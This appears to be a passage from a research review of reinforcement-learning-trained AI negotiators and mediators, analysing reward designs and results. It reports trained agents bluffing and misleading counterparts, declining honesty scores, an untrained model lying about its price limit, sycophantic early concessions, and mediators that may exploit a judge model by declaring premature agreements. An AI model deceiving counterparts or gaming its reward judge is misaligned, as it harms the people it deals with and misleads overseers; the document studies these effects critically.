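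The smallest seller, trained at the higher rate, became more stubborn despite the penalty. In its failed talks, it kept making counter-offers without conceding. Its better terms raised its score over all talks by about 0.07, while penalties for the extra failures lowered it by about 0.02. A penalty of 0.3 cannot deter an agent from refusing if refusing usually gets it a better price. The improvement came entirely from one of the two test buyers, so it may not carry over to others.

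An agent can also fail in more than one way, and the reward may treat these differently. Bansal, Breisch and Nguyen (2026), in *AI for Business*, a project report from Arizona State University, trained an agent on CaSiNo, a collection of 1,030 dialogues in which two campers divide food, water and firewood. One part of the reward scores each move as follows:

2 × (points / maximum) − 0.5 for proposing or accepting a division, −1 for walking away, 0 for any other move

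If either camper walks away, both get zero points. Walking away scores −1, while accepting a deal worth zero points would score −0.5. Rejecting an offer without walking away scores 0, and the talks end anyway when the turns run out. An agent that rejects the final offer therefore scores a full point more than one that walks away, though neither gets a deal. It even does better on this part of the reward than an agent that accepts a deal worth less than a quarter of the maximum points. The reward's other parts, which score such things as format and strategic talk, also affect the choice.

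The researchers tested the trained agent and the untrained model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, against opponents instructed to behave in different ways. Against uncompromising opponents, the trained agent reached a deal more often than the untrained model (79.7% of talks versus 76.0%) but averaged fewer points (17.51 versus 18.13). Bansal and colleagues conclude that an agent's agreement rate and its points can change independently.

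Their numbers only weakly support that. Each pairing had 200 talks spread over four kinds of opponent, so the gap in agreement comes to about two deals. The comparison of points also depends on whether the averages include failed talks. If they cover only deals, the trained agent earned slightly more over all talks, about 14.0 points to 13.8. The report gives the maximum as 15 points, which is lower than the averages. With three packages of each item, worth 5, 4 and 3 points apiece, the maximum would be 36. A wrong maximum in the reward would also change the point at which accepting beats rejecting. The project did not count loss-making deals, but none were possible, because walking away was worth zero points and no division was worth less.

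### Budgets and judges in place of a walk-away value

A developer can also set a target and reward the agent for reaching it. Yu, Lee and Feng (2026), in *STRETCH the Boundaries*, trained a buyer that bargains over second-hand goods with a seller played by GPT-4o-mini. For each reply the buyer considers, the program simulates the rest of the conversation several times:

reward for a reply = simulated futures that end in a deal within budget / all simulated futures

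Another call to GPT-4o-mini judges the outcome of each negotiation. The model is instructed to answer 1 if the deal strictly satisfies the buyer's secret constraint and 0 otherwise. Elsewhere the paper describes the reward a little differently, as a joint score for reaching a deal and for consistent strategy.

Under the share-of-futures rule, any deal within budget counts as 1, while an over-budget deal and a failed negotiation both count as 0. The budget, rather than the no-deal reward, therefore determines the highest price the agent has reason to accept. If the homeowner's budget were $600, the same as the cost of going to court, the agent would have reason to accept any price up to $600 but no reason to prefer $520 to $600. With a budget of $450, it would get nothing for settling at $520, although that would save the homeowner $80 compared with court. With a budget of $700, it would be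 rewarded for settling at $700, which would leave the homeowner $100 worse off than going to court.

Nothing ties the budget to what the buyer would get by walking away. The model being trained writes the budget itself, from the item's description and price. It also earns a reward for this, which is highest when the buyer meets the target in half its attempts:

reward for a budget = (*q* × (1 − *q*))^α

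where *q* is the buyer's success rate and α adjusts how sharply the reward falls away from the peak. The budget therefore follows the agent's current skill, and should become stricter as the agent improves. An example from late in training gives the buyer an "absolute limit" of $110, then tells it to offer $115 if the seller rejects $100. A judge applying the limit strictly would have to fail any deal at $115.

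Yu and colleagues report that training a version of Qwen2.5 as the buyer raised the agreement rate from 33% to 79% and lowered the final price from 83% to 61% of the initial one. With Llama 3.1, agreement rose from 41% to 75% and the price fell from 91% to 73%. The reward does not favour a lower price within a given budget, so the improvement in price may have come from tighter budgets. But aiming for budgets that the Qwen buyer met only a fifth of the time gave worse results, with 66% agreement at 83% of the initial price. Some of the improvement may also reflect adaptation to GPT-4o-mini, which both plays the seller and judges the outcome, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The three reported measures are the length of the talks, the agreement rate and the price, none of which separately counts deals over budget.

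In *STRETCH* the judge at least checks a price. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, had models discuss moral dilemmas in which there is no price to check. In one, a therapist learns that a client committed a crime for which someone else is in prison. One copy of Qwen3 argues for keeping the client's confidence, and a frozen copy argues for justice for the prisoner. After each turn, GPT-4o-mini decides whether they have agreed on a concrete plan. If they agree within seven turns, the model being trained summarises the plan, and GPT-4o-mini scores the summary:

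*r* = judge's score from 0 to 5 if the two agree, 0 if they do not

The score measures how well the plan fits an ideal the researchers call Collective Agency, which combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. It does not measure how well the plan serves either side's aims. Failure scores zero, the lowest possible score, so any plan the judge scores above zero gets a higher reward than leaving the disagreement open. One of the two sides might be better off with an open disagreement than with the agreed plan, but the reward does not account for that.

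Comparing runs in groups makes a failure count heavily. This project uses groups of eight, subtracting the group's average from each run's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In an invented example, seven runs agree and score 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, while the eighth fails and scores 0. The average is 3.5 and the standard deviation 1.5, so the failed run gets −2.33, a run scoring 4 gets +0.33, and a run scoring 5 gets +1. If the eighth run had agreed and scored 4, a score of 4 would have been average and received 0, and the difference between a 3 and a 5 would have been about twice as large. One failure therefore raises the normalized score of an ordinary agreement and narrows the gap between better and worse ones.

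During training, the agreement rate on test dilemmas rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds before agreement fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2, as judge, preferred the trained model's resolutions to the untrained model's in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the method for choosing each word. Anantaprayoon and colleagues did not measure how well the plans satisfied each side, and they acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. They also did not separate the effects of the parts of their method, so the rise in agreement may not come from the zero reward for failed negotiations.

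Their comparison with a third model suggests the concern about speed is justified. They trained this model on the same ideal, but with single questions instead of negotiations. It also reached agreement faster than the untrained model (about 1.7 rounds versus 2.1), but the judge preferred its resolutions in only about 40% of comparisons.

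## Tactics learned against softer counterparts

A negotiator rewarded for its own score gains by taking whatever the other side will give, and some counterparts give a lot because they concede early or believe false claims. Three training studies that rewarded agents for their own score, not for reaching agreement, show what the agents learned to do with such counterparts.

### A buyer trained on its savings

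In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the buyer was a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and the seller was an untrained copy of it. They haggled over products from Amazon price histories, with 802 products for training and 128 for testing. The buyer knew its own budget, and the seller knew its own cost. The buyer spoke first, and the talks lasted at most six rounds. The program blocked any sale below cost, so the buyer could not profit if the seller mistakenly agreed to one. As with Bergemann and colleagues' models, the buyer's reward was its share of the available gain, or 0 for no deal.

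This reward could be negative, though. It was budget minus price, divided by |budget − cost|. Because of the absolute value, a deal above the budget scored below zero even where no zone of agreement existed. The program kept the reward between −1 and 1, and gave −1 to a buyer that offered more than its budget or broke the message format.

Each of the 60 training steps used 512 negotiations, eight for each of 64 products. Before training, the buyer opened with offers close to its whole budget. In the first 12 steps its opening offers fell sharply, and it kept more of the gain. Between steps 12 and 20 these offers were so low that the seller kept refusing. Negotiations ran longer, the agreement rate reached its lowest point, and the average reward stopped rising because failed negotiations cancelled out a few excellent deals. The buyer then raised its opening offers slightly, and the agreement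 rate recovered by about step 30. After that, its opening offers fell again, but the agreement rate stayed near 90%.

The researchers attribute this last phase to persuasion, and they show two negotiations over the same bottle of cologne. The list price was $70, the buyer's budget $56 and the seller's cost $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, the buyer offered $56 and said this was its maximum. The seller accepted, so the buyer got none of the gain.

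The trained buyer opened at $10 and said it was short of money. The seller falsely claimed it couldn't go below $30. The buyer offered $25, the seller asked for $35, and the buyer offered $30, saying, "I can go no higher. That's my best offer." The buyer could have paid $26 more. The seller accepted, and the buyer took about 79% of the gain.

The bluff seems to have worked, because the seller noted in its private reasoning that the buyer had capped its offer at $30. But one dialogue can't show that the change in the last phase was in the buyer's wording. The study tracked offers, prices and the length of talks, all of which would also improve if the buyer had only learned which numbers the seller would accept. Keeping the trained buyer's offers but replacing its messages with neutral ones could separate the effect of wording from the effect of better offers.

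The researchers then tested the trained buyer against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and against versions of the training seller with an added instruction to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost everything. Scores in the table are average rewards over all talks. Dividing the trained buyer's score by its agreement rate gives its rough share of the gain per deal. The paper gives two different figures for each of two GPT-5.4 buyer scores, and the table shows both.

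| Seller | Trained buyer's score | Trained buyer's agreement rate | Trained buyer's share per deal (approx.) | Untrained buyer's score | GPT-5.4 buyer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.766 | 92.0% | 83% | 0.013 | 0.402 |
| Begging | 0.695 | 76.6% | 91% | −0.017 | 0.380 |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 73.2% | 68% | −0.158 | 0.126 or 0.227 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | 75.0% | 54% | −0.274 | 0.182 |
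| Unyielding | 0.117 | 40.0% | 29% | −0.369 | −0.001 or 0.026 |

In the invented invoice dispute, a homeowner's agent that took 83% of the gain would settle at $517, leaving the contractor $17 better off than in court. The tactics also worked against GPT-5.4, which the buyer had not trained against, though more talks failed. A GPT-5.4 buyer reached agreement with the same seller 91.4% of the time.

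The begging seller had instructions to sound desperate and plead for a better price at every turn. It had no instructions to concede, yet the trained buyer gained more per deal against it than against the ordinary seller. The buyer also reached fewer deals with the begging seller, so its overall score was lower. If the talks that failed were mostly those in which the begging seller held out, the completed deals would make that seller look more generous than it was.

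The paper attributes other models' poor results against the begging seller to "artificial empathy". The GPT-5.4 buyer showed little sign of this, scoring 0.402 against the ordinary seller and 0.380 against the begging one.

### Lying, believing and who knows what

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, asked whether training agents for profit also changes how honest they are and how readily they believe the other side. Their buyers and sellers bargained over cheap groceries such as rice, salt and tinned tuna. In each round, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. A zone of agreement always existed, but the researchers varied who knew the price limits that defined it. In some cases both sides knew both limits, in others only one side did, and in others each side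 knew only its own limit and the range from which the program drew the other's.

GPT-5.2 judged each dialogue with access to both sides' true limits. It scored honesty about one's own limit from 0 (an outright lie) to 4 (helpful even against one's own interest), with 2 for keeping quiet without misleading anyone. It scored credulity, the readiness to accept claims one can't check, on a similar scale.

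Miceli-Barone and colleagues first tested five untrained models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. When only one side knew both limits, that side scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, so it usually misled without quite lying. Models sometimes lied outright. A seller played by Claude Opus 4.7 was willing to sell a loaf of bread for $1.32, but told the buyer it couldn't go below $2.30 and got that price.

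Misleading the other side did not generally lead to a better deal. Buyers who didn't know the seller's limit took 58% to 70% of the gain against sellers who knew both limits, and sellers who didn't know the buyer's limit took 62% to 68%. Bargaining theory predicts that the informed side does better. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side opened with an ambitious price and the informed side moved towards it.

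They then trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own share of the gain, with a reward of 0 for no deal. They used two algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how they limit each update. In buyer-only training, the buyer was given both limits and faced a fixed, untrained seller that was given only its own. Seller-only training reversed the roles. The table shows changes from the untrained model in the same information condition as in training. Price changes and gains are fractions of the zone's width, so 0.45 would be $45 on the invoice.

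| Trained side | Price in deals | Trained side's gain over all talks | Trained side's honesty | Other side's credulity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 | no clear change |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 | no clear change |
| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 | +0.46 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 | no clear change |

The CISPO seller's average price was above the buyer's limit. In the invoice example, this would be like a homeowner paying $602.50 to avoid a court case expected to cost $600. The untrained buyer often failed to hold to its limit, and the trained seller exploited this. But the agreement rate also fell by 28 percentage points, so the seller's gain rose much less than its price.

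Training lowered the buyer's prices by 0.29 to 0.46 when the buyer knew the seller's limit, but by only 0.12 to 0.21 when it didn't. Trained sellers, by contrast, raised prices by nearly half the zone's width even when neither side knew the other's limit. So many of these talks failed that the sellers' average gain fell by 0.10 with GRPO and 0.28 with CISPO. The sellers had learned to bargain hard in informed talks, and the same tactics did not work when they had to guess the buyer's limit. Their honesty also fell further in these uninformed talks than in the condition they had trained in.

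In joint training, a single model learned both roles through self-play. Against the untrained model, the trained one raised prices as a seller by much more than it lowered them as a buyer. When it played both sides, fewer talks ended in a deal. The total gain fell by up to 0.14 of what was available. The main text gives that figure for the model's talks with itself, but the appendix gives it for talks between the trained seller and an untrained buyer. Where neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO, and the buyer's credulity rose by about 0.15.

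A printed example shows what joint training changed. The seller would accept as little as $4.52 for a bag of salt, and the buyer would pay up to $6.17. Before training, the buyer offered its full $6.17 at once, the seller asked $5.50, and they traded at $5.84. After training, the buyer offered $5.50 and the seller asked $7.00. They settled in the second round at $6.50, so the buyer would have done better buying elsewhere. The opening messages were equally bland before and after training, with each side hoping for a fair price.

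The judge gave the seller 2 for honesty before training and 0 after it. The seller's opening message makes no claim about its limit and only appeals for a price that benefits both sides, so the score may partly reflect the $7.00 demand. The judge also saw the true limits, which may have led it to score ordinary politeness as deceit when the price was excessive. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the harm more to the offers than to the language. The fall in honesty also depends on how the reward is used in training. Their standard method ranked the runs in each group from worst to best. Without this step, the CISPO buyer's fall in honesty shrank from 0.36 to 0.18, while the GRPO buyer's shrank only from 0.35 to 0.30.

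The findings on price are therefore stronger than those on lying, and those on how readily buyers believe sellers are weaker still. An untrained buyer became more trusting with the GRPO seller but not with the CISPO seller, although the CISPO seller scored lower for honesty. The trained buyers became slightly more credulous when neither side knew the other's limit. This recurred in about ten training runs, but nothing in the buyers' reward obviously explains it.

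### Opponents that concede on a schedule

Agents learned to exploit soft opponents before language models were used for bargaining. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks that exchanged only numbers. The two sides had 20 rounds to divide three items. The agent valued the items at 1, 2 and 3 points, while its opponent valued them at 3, 2 and 1. If they reached a deal, the agent earned the value of its share. If time ran out, it earned −1.

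Some opponents lowered their demands as the clock ran, whatever the agent did. At round *t* out of *T*, such an opponent insisted on this fraction of its maximum score:

demand = 1 − (*t* / *T*)^(1/*c*)

With *c* = 1 the demand falls steadily. With *c* below 1 the opponent holds out until late, and with *c* above 1 it gives way early. Against any of them, waiting brings a better offer. If the deal also loses value with each round, so that a fraction *d* survives, the agent's best moment to settle is

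*t* = −1 / (*c* ln *d*), or the deadline if that comes sooner

With *d* = 0.9, the best moment is about round 9.5 against a steady conceder and round 4.7 against one with *c* = 2. If waiting loses nothing, the agent should hold out until the deadline against all of them.

The trained agents came close to this. One network decided when to accept and learned to refuse early offers, though it usually settled a little before the best moment. Another made the offers and learned to ask for so much that the opponent would refuse until late. When delay did not reduce the score, the talks ended on average in round 16.9 against an opponent that held out (*c* = 0.3) and in round 15.1 against a steady conceder. The agent's expected score was about 84% of its maximum.

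Opponents that responded to the agent did better. Chang tried two versions of tit-for-tat, which answers each concession with one of similar size. The simple version measured concessions by its own values, and the agent learned to take the two items it valued most, worth 5 of its 6 points. The other version also estimated the agent's preferences and shaped its offers to suit them. Against that version, the agent settled in about four moves, near an even split of 4 points each. Agents may behave better towards opponents that understand their preferences and match their concessions, but the quick, even deal may also partly reflect a penalty for delay, which applied only in the second test.

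### Language models as the soft side

The assistants now doing the bargaining are often soft themselves. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also reports results for 15 buyers without the bargaining training, some of them the same model with and without extended reasoning. None took more than 44% of the gain per deal, and the weakest took 5%. The untrained Qwen3 buyer went over its budget, the one rule that protected it, more often against firmer sellers. It did so in 10% of talks with the ordinary seller, 32% with GPT-5.4 and 37% with the unyielding seller.

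Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, suggest that the cause is how developers train chat assistants. People rate the assistants' answers and tend to favour agreeable ones. Models trained on these ratings become sycophantic, meaning they go along with what the other person believes or wants. In a negotiation, they would therefore make concessions early.

The explanation is plausible, but their experiment does not test it. Pairs of Meta's Llama models divided two goods of 100 units each. One agent valued a unit of the first good at 2 and the second at 1, and the other agent had the opposite values. The best total value is 400, reached when each agent takes the good it prefers. An even split of both goods gives 300, or 75% of the best total. In free conversation, the two models' deals averaged 75% and 76%, which looks like a habit of splitting both goods evenly.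 But the total would also be 300 if one agent handed over both goods, so it cannot show whether either agent gave way. Testing the explanation would require comparing the same model's concessions before and after training on people's ratings.

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) set six models of varying strength, all since superseded, against each other in replays of three bargaining games. In the simplest, a seller with a limit of 40 faced a buyer with a limit of 60, and every model played 120 games in each role. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini earned little in either, although its scores on general reasoning tests were close to those of the full GPT-4.1. In a second game, one side proposed how to divide a pot and the other could refuse, leaving both with nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept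 an average of 83.35 units when it proposed to GPT-4.1 mini.

A more capable model does not always bargain more firmly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet earned the second-highest score as a seller but did poorly as a buyer. GPT-5.4 shows the same split in the table above. As a buyer, it took only about 20% of the gain per deal when the seller was also GPT-5.4. The Qwen3 buyer, a smaller model trained to bargain, did better against that seller than GPT-5.4 did.

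Part of the buyers' weakness may come from letting the seller name the first price. When Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each played both sides of 100 sales, the seller's opening price closely predicted the final one, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.78. Most final prices were close to the opening price. Ríos and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning that the first number influences the ones that follow. A buyer who barely moves the price has in effect made an early concession by letting the seller set it.

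### Taking more, adapting, and seeking out the soft side

These results support different parts of the claim that trained negotiators exploit weaker counterparts, and to different degrees.

There is good evidence that trained agents take more from soft opponents. The Qwen3 buyer scored six times as much against the ordinary seller as against the unyielding one. The sellers in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study gained from buyers that didn't guard their limits, and Chang's agents gained by outlasting opponents that conceded automatically. An agent can do this without noticing whom it is dealing with. If the homeowner's agent in the invoice example always offers $510 and never moves, it gains $90 from a contractor who gives way and nothing from one who refuses, though it treats both the same.

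The evidence that an agent behaves differently towards soft opponents is weaker. Chang's networks could respond to the opponent's latest offer, which they took as input. But Chang mostly trained separately for each rate of concession, so the differences are largely between agents that practised on different opponents. The Qwen3 buyer spoke first, so its opening offer could not depend on how the seller behaved. Its later offers could, but the researchers report its scores against each seller, not how quickly it conceded. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' agents did better with some kinds of information, but an agent can know the other side's limit without being able to tell that it will give in. A direct test would give one trained buyer two transcripts that differ only in how much the seller has just conceded, and compare the buyer's next offers.

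No study here shows an agent seeking out softer counterparts, because the researchers chose each opponent and the agent could only bargain with it or walk away. A seller with two buyers could spend its time on the one who gives way. A mediator can make a similar choice in every dispute, because it decides which party to press next. These studies did not reward such a choice, so the absence of the behaviour is not evidence that training would not produce it.

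## Mediators trained on a judge's verdict that the dispute is resolved

Mediators have no score of their own, so Wei and colleagues trained ProMediAgent, their mediator for Chinese civil disputes, on a judge model's ratings of the conversation. Reinforcement learning on those ratings raised the share of simulated disputes that the judge counted as resolved from 77% to 91%, but the parties' attitudes shifted hardly any more than they had before the training.

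### Cases, strategies and the planner

Wei and colleagues' 972 cases come from 15 published books on mediation. Neighbourhood, labour, family and land disputes make up about 72% of them, and the average case has between three and four parties.

Because the books vary in format, a chain of language models turned each case into a dialogue. One model standardized the text, another supplied the relevant law, a third listed the people involved and the agreement they reached, and the last wrote a conversation to fit those notes. The researchers told the last model that mediation typically ends with an agreement. A mediator trained on these dialogues probably sees few examples, if any, in which the parties are right to go to court instead.

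The eleven strategies come mostly from Chinese manuals for mediators. Some only gather information, but several can be used to pressure a party. A mediator can bring in a party's relatives or friends, or praise a party for being reasonable. In one example of perspective-taking, the mediator reminds Xiao Xu that the other party helped him when he badly needed it. In an example of "strategic ambiguity", the mediator tells Mr Wu that young couples argue and there is no need to dwell on who is right.

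The planner, a small language model called RoBERTa-large, picks the strategies, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes the messages. The planner was first trained to predict the strategies in the reconstructed dialogues, and then trained on 1,000 simulated disputes. Talks count as failures if they reach 20 turns without a resolution, where a turn is one message from the mediator or a party.

One model writes the message and chooses whom to address, and another decides who speaks next, so the planner has no direct way to aim an appeal to sympathy at one party. The planner could learn when such appeals tend to work, and it could aim them indirectly, for example by choosing perspective-taking just after the softer party has spoken.

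### What the judge's answers are worth

After each message from the mediator, the judge gives one of its four answers, from a worsened situation to one "explicitly resolved". The average of several sampled answers determines whether the talks end as a success, and it is also the reward. Each choice of strategy gets credit for all the rewards from that point on:

*G*(turn *t*) = *r*(*t*) + γ · *r*(*t* + 1) + γ² · *r*(*t* + 2) + … up to the last turn, with γ = 0.999

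With γ this close to 1, a resolution ten turns later counts for almost as much as an immediate one.

Wei and colleagues do not state the number attached to each answer, but Deng and colleagues, whose method they follow, used these values in three tasks:

| Task | Judge's answers and their values | Average needed for success |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | worse −1, same −0.5, better 0.5, solved 1 | 0.5 |
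| Tutoring | wrong −1, not tried −0.5, partly right 0.5, right 1 | 1 |
| Bargaining | no deal −1, deal 1 | 1 |

In bargaining, these values only decide whether the talks are over, and the buyer's reward for a deal depends on the price. The threshold for emotional support is low enough that a conversation ends as a success when nine of ten sampled answers are "better" and one is "solved", for an average of 0.55. A mediator under the same rule could succeed by calming the parties down without resolving their dispute.

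The results suggest that Wei and colleagues used a higher threshold. They report the share of disputes resolved and the average score at the last turn, with failures included. An untrained mediator played by Qwen2.5-7B, with another model advising it, resolved 76.7% of its disputes and had an average last score of 0.915. Even if every success scored 1, the failures must have averaged at least

(0.915 − 0.767) / 0.233 ≈ 0.64

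With a threshold of 0.5, failures could not have averaged that much. The calculation assumes that no answer is worth more than 1.

By the same arithmetic, the disputes that ProMediAgent left unresolved averaged at least 0.44 before reinforcement learning and 0.38 after it. So the reward for no deal is often well above zero, because the judge gives credit for improvement. This makes the incentive to reach agreement weaker than it would be with a reward of 1 for a deal and 0 for none. But the credit depends on how the conversation went, not on what the parties get by walking away. In the invented invoice dispute, the contractor collects $500 after court costs whether the talks end politely or in a shouting match, yet the judge could score the two endings very differently.

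It is also unclear whether the reward favours quick or slow mediation. Deng and colleagues replace the judge's score with −0.1 on every unfinished turn, but the formulas Wei and colleagues print include no such deduction. If every unfinished turn is judged "improved", worth 0.5, and "resolved" is worth 1, then without the deduction a mediator that resolves a dispute with its fifth message gets 3 in total, and one that takes ten messages gets 5.5. With the deduction, the totals are 0.6 and 0.1.

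### What reinforcement learning changed

Wei and colleagues also measured how far the parties themselves moved. A model gives each party's statements one of four states, from 0 for denying any responsibility to 3 for explicitly accepting a resolution. For one dispute the measure is

stance change = sum over parties of (last state − first state) / number of parties

They average this over all the disputes and call the result Mean Attribute Difference (MAD). The table shows it beside the judge's verdicts. ProCoT is a prompting method in which the model analyses the conversation before picking a strategy.

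| Mediator | Resolved, according to the judge | Average turns | Stance change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of strategy | 67.7% | 12.64 | 0.769 |
| ProMediAgent, no training | 68.9% | 12.56 | 0.803 |
| ProMediAgent, imitation only | 76.9% | 11.64 | 0.967 |
| ProMediAgent, imitation and reinforcement | 90.7% | 10.34 | 0.989 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), plain prompt | 85.2% | 10.67 | 0.820 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), ProCoT prompt | 81.7% | 11.09 | 0.972 |

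Imitation raised the stance change by 0.16 and reinforcement learning by only 0.02, although reinforcement learning added more resolutions. Wei and colleagues attribute the small gain to the reward, which contains no explicit signal about the parties' states. The test set had about 97 cases, so the extra resolutions from reinforcement learning amount to roughly 13 disputes. If those disputes account for the whole rise in stance change, their parties moved only about 0.16 of a step further than they had when the talks failed. That is very little if a resolution means that the parties accept the terms. Alternatively, the parties may have moved further in the newly resolved disputes and less far in the rest.

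The average number of turns fell because the trained mediator fails less often, and failed talks last 20 turns. Among successful mediations, the average was about 9.1 turns before reinforcement learning and 9.4 after it. The shorter overall average is therefore no evidence that the trained mediator closes disputes early. It could still be doing so in some cases, because the newly resolved disputes may be harder ones that take longer and hide faster finishes elsewhere.

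The simulated parties also settle easily. A planner that picks strategies at random resolves two thirds of the disputes, and Wei and colleagues do not report how many the parties would settle without a mediator. Testing uses the same kind of judge and simulated parties as training, so some of the gain may come from learning what this judge accepts.

### Short-cut Resolution

Wei and colleagues noticed that mediators sometimes reached a superficial agreement without addressing all of the parties' claims. They call this Short-cut Resolution and say it arises when models "exploit the reward model" to end the dialogue early.

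Wei and colleagues print extracts from two mediations of the same dispute. Two large cats attacked Mrs Qiu's dog while she was walking it. When she picked up the dog and kicked the cats, they bit and scratched her legs until they bled. She and the cats' owner, Mr Li, disagreed about who should pay her medical costs.

In the shortcut dialogue, Mr Li says he will take only partial responsibility because the cat attacked after Mrs Qiu kicked at it. Mrs Qiu replies that the owner should be mainly responsible, and that she will compromise but needs her costs covered fairly. The mediator then states that Mr Li bears the main responsibility, tells Mrs Qiu to mind her safety, and announces that both have agreed to compromise. Mr Li had accepted only part of the blame, and they had not agreed on a payment. The judge still gave a final score of 1.0 after 12 turns.

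If 1 is the top value, as in the work of Deng and colleagues, an average of 1 means that every sampled answer was "explicitly resolved". Averaging evens out random differences between samples, but it cannot correct a mistake that they all share. Deng and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 50 conversations per task. On emotional support, it scored 93.4 out of 100 with ten samples and 88.2 with one. Wei and colleagues report no such comparison for their mediation judge.

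The mediator in this dialogue was ChatGPT with the ProCoT prompt. It was not trained on this reward, so it cannot have learned to exploit the judge. The dialogue shows that the judge can accept an agreement too early, but not that training made such agreements more common. The only dialogue that Wei and colleagues print from their trained mediator is the thorough one.

There is still reason to expect that training could do so. One of the eleven strategies, which the planner can choose at any turn, is "Reaching a Mediation Agreement", in which the mediator announces that the parties have settled. If the judge tends to rule a dispute resolved because of this announcement, choosing the strategy early earns more reward, and reinforcement learning would make that choice more likely. Wei and colleagues could check this by counting how early the planner picks the strategy before and after reinforcement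 learning, and how often a party's last statement in a "resolved" dispute falls short of acceptance. They already record the data for both counts.

### What the stance measure rewards

Wei and colleagues present their stance measure as a way to catch shortcuts, and it does so in the example. Both parties started at 0. In the shortcut dialogue they ended at 1 and 2, an average stance change of 1.5. In ProMediAgent's 14-turn dialogue both ended at 3, for the maximum of 3.0.

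But the thorough dialogue also has problems. Mrs Qiu begins by saying that Mr Li should cover all her medical costs and ends by accepting that he will cover part of them. The printed agreement does not specify the share. This may be a fair result, since she kicked the cats, although she did so after they had attacked her dog. The stance measure rewards acceptance on any terms, so it does not specifically favour cutting the injured person's claim. It would be 3.0 whether Mr Li agreed to pay a tenth of the bill, nine tenths or all of it.

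The instructions for the model that assigns the states describe the lowest one as refusing to discuss, directly refuting the other side, or "persistent insistence on own views". A party who stands firm therefore gets the same state whether their case is weak or strong. The states draw on a theory of how people gradually change their health habits, where the direction of progress is clear, as when someone is trying to lose weight. It is less clear in a dispute, because the person who won't change position may be right.

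The invoice dispute makes this concrete. Suppose, as an illustration, that both parties start at 0 and the mediator proposes a settlement of $450:

| How the talks end (illustration) | Contractor's last state | Homeowner's last state | Stance change | Contractor's gain | Homeowner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept $450 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | −$50 | $150 |
| Both accept $550 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | $50 | $50 |
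| Contractor refuses $450 and they go to court | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | $0 | $0 |

The contractor is right to refuse $450, because going to court is worth $500. But the refusal halves the average stance change, making it the same as in the shortcut dialogue. The average also does not show whether both parties moved halfway or one accepted and the other did not move at all. This matters more in disputes with many parties, where one unhappy party has little effect on the average.

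A party can move towards acceptance without giving up, because it learned something during the mediation or found that it cares less about an issue than it thought. Hale and Gratch asked their disputants to state their preferences again after the talks, and the rankings before and after correlated only moderately (0.58). Some of that difference may come from careless answers, but some may reflect a real change of mind. The stance measure does not distinguish a party that has changed its mind from one that has given up.

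Wei and colleagues checked the stance measure against human judgment. Eight experienced human mediators judged whether disputes were complete, and any two of them agreed 87% of the time. Stance change correlated with their judgments at 0.74, and with the judge model's success rate at 0.68. This supports the claim that parties move further in disputes that people consider finished. To show that the stance measure matches human judgment better than the judge model does, Wei and colleagues would also have to report how well the judge model's verdicts match the human ones. The comparison used disputes mediated by an untrained Qwen2.5-14B, so it does not check ProMediAgent's resolutions. The human mediators also judged only whether disputes were complete, and people can complete a dispute on unfair terms.

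The accuracy of the state labels is less of a worry. The model that assigns them, also Qwen2.5-14B, scored 84 out of 100 against the majority view of eight annotators with expertise in psychology. Its mistakes add noise, but even perfect labels would not distinguish a good settlement from a bad one.

### Other ways to train and test a mediator

Deng and colleagues' emotional-support agent is the system most similar to ProMediAgent. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 73% to 85%. People compared its replies with those of another system, which consults an "expert" model before each message. They preferred the trained agent's suggestions in 52% of cases and the other system's in 12%, but for comforting the patient they preferred the other system, by 27% to 14%. This is only weak evidence that a reward for solving the problem can leave out other things a helper should do, because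 the trained agent comforted patients better than two further systems did.

ProMediAgent's training is limited because the researchers did not set the simulated parties' temperaments. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* does this by giving each party a conflict style, based on how far it pursues its own concerns and how far it tries to satisfy the other side's. A competing party does only the former, a collaborating party does both, a compromising party does each to a moderate degree, and an avoiding party does neither. The scheme's remaining style is accommodating, in which a party puts the other side's concerns first. Researchers could run the invoice dispute with an accommodating contractor and a competing homeowner, then swap the styles and compare the prices. Wei and colleagues did not vary the styles or score the terms, so their results cannot show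 whether ProMediAgent favours the competing side.

A mediator's reward can also keep the parties' results separate. The mediator in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acts in a game without conversation, which avoids the problems of judging a dialogue. It learns to estimate a separate return for each agent instead of a single number. It learns the future part of each return first, then takes account of the rewards the agent has already received. The method requires returns that a program can calculate, so it could work in the invoice dispute but not in a quarrel over a cat bite. In the invoice dispute, the two returns would be −50 and 150 for a settlement at $450, and 50 and 50 for one at $550.

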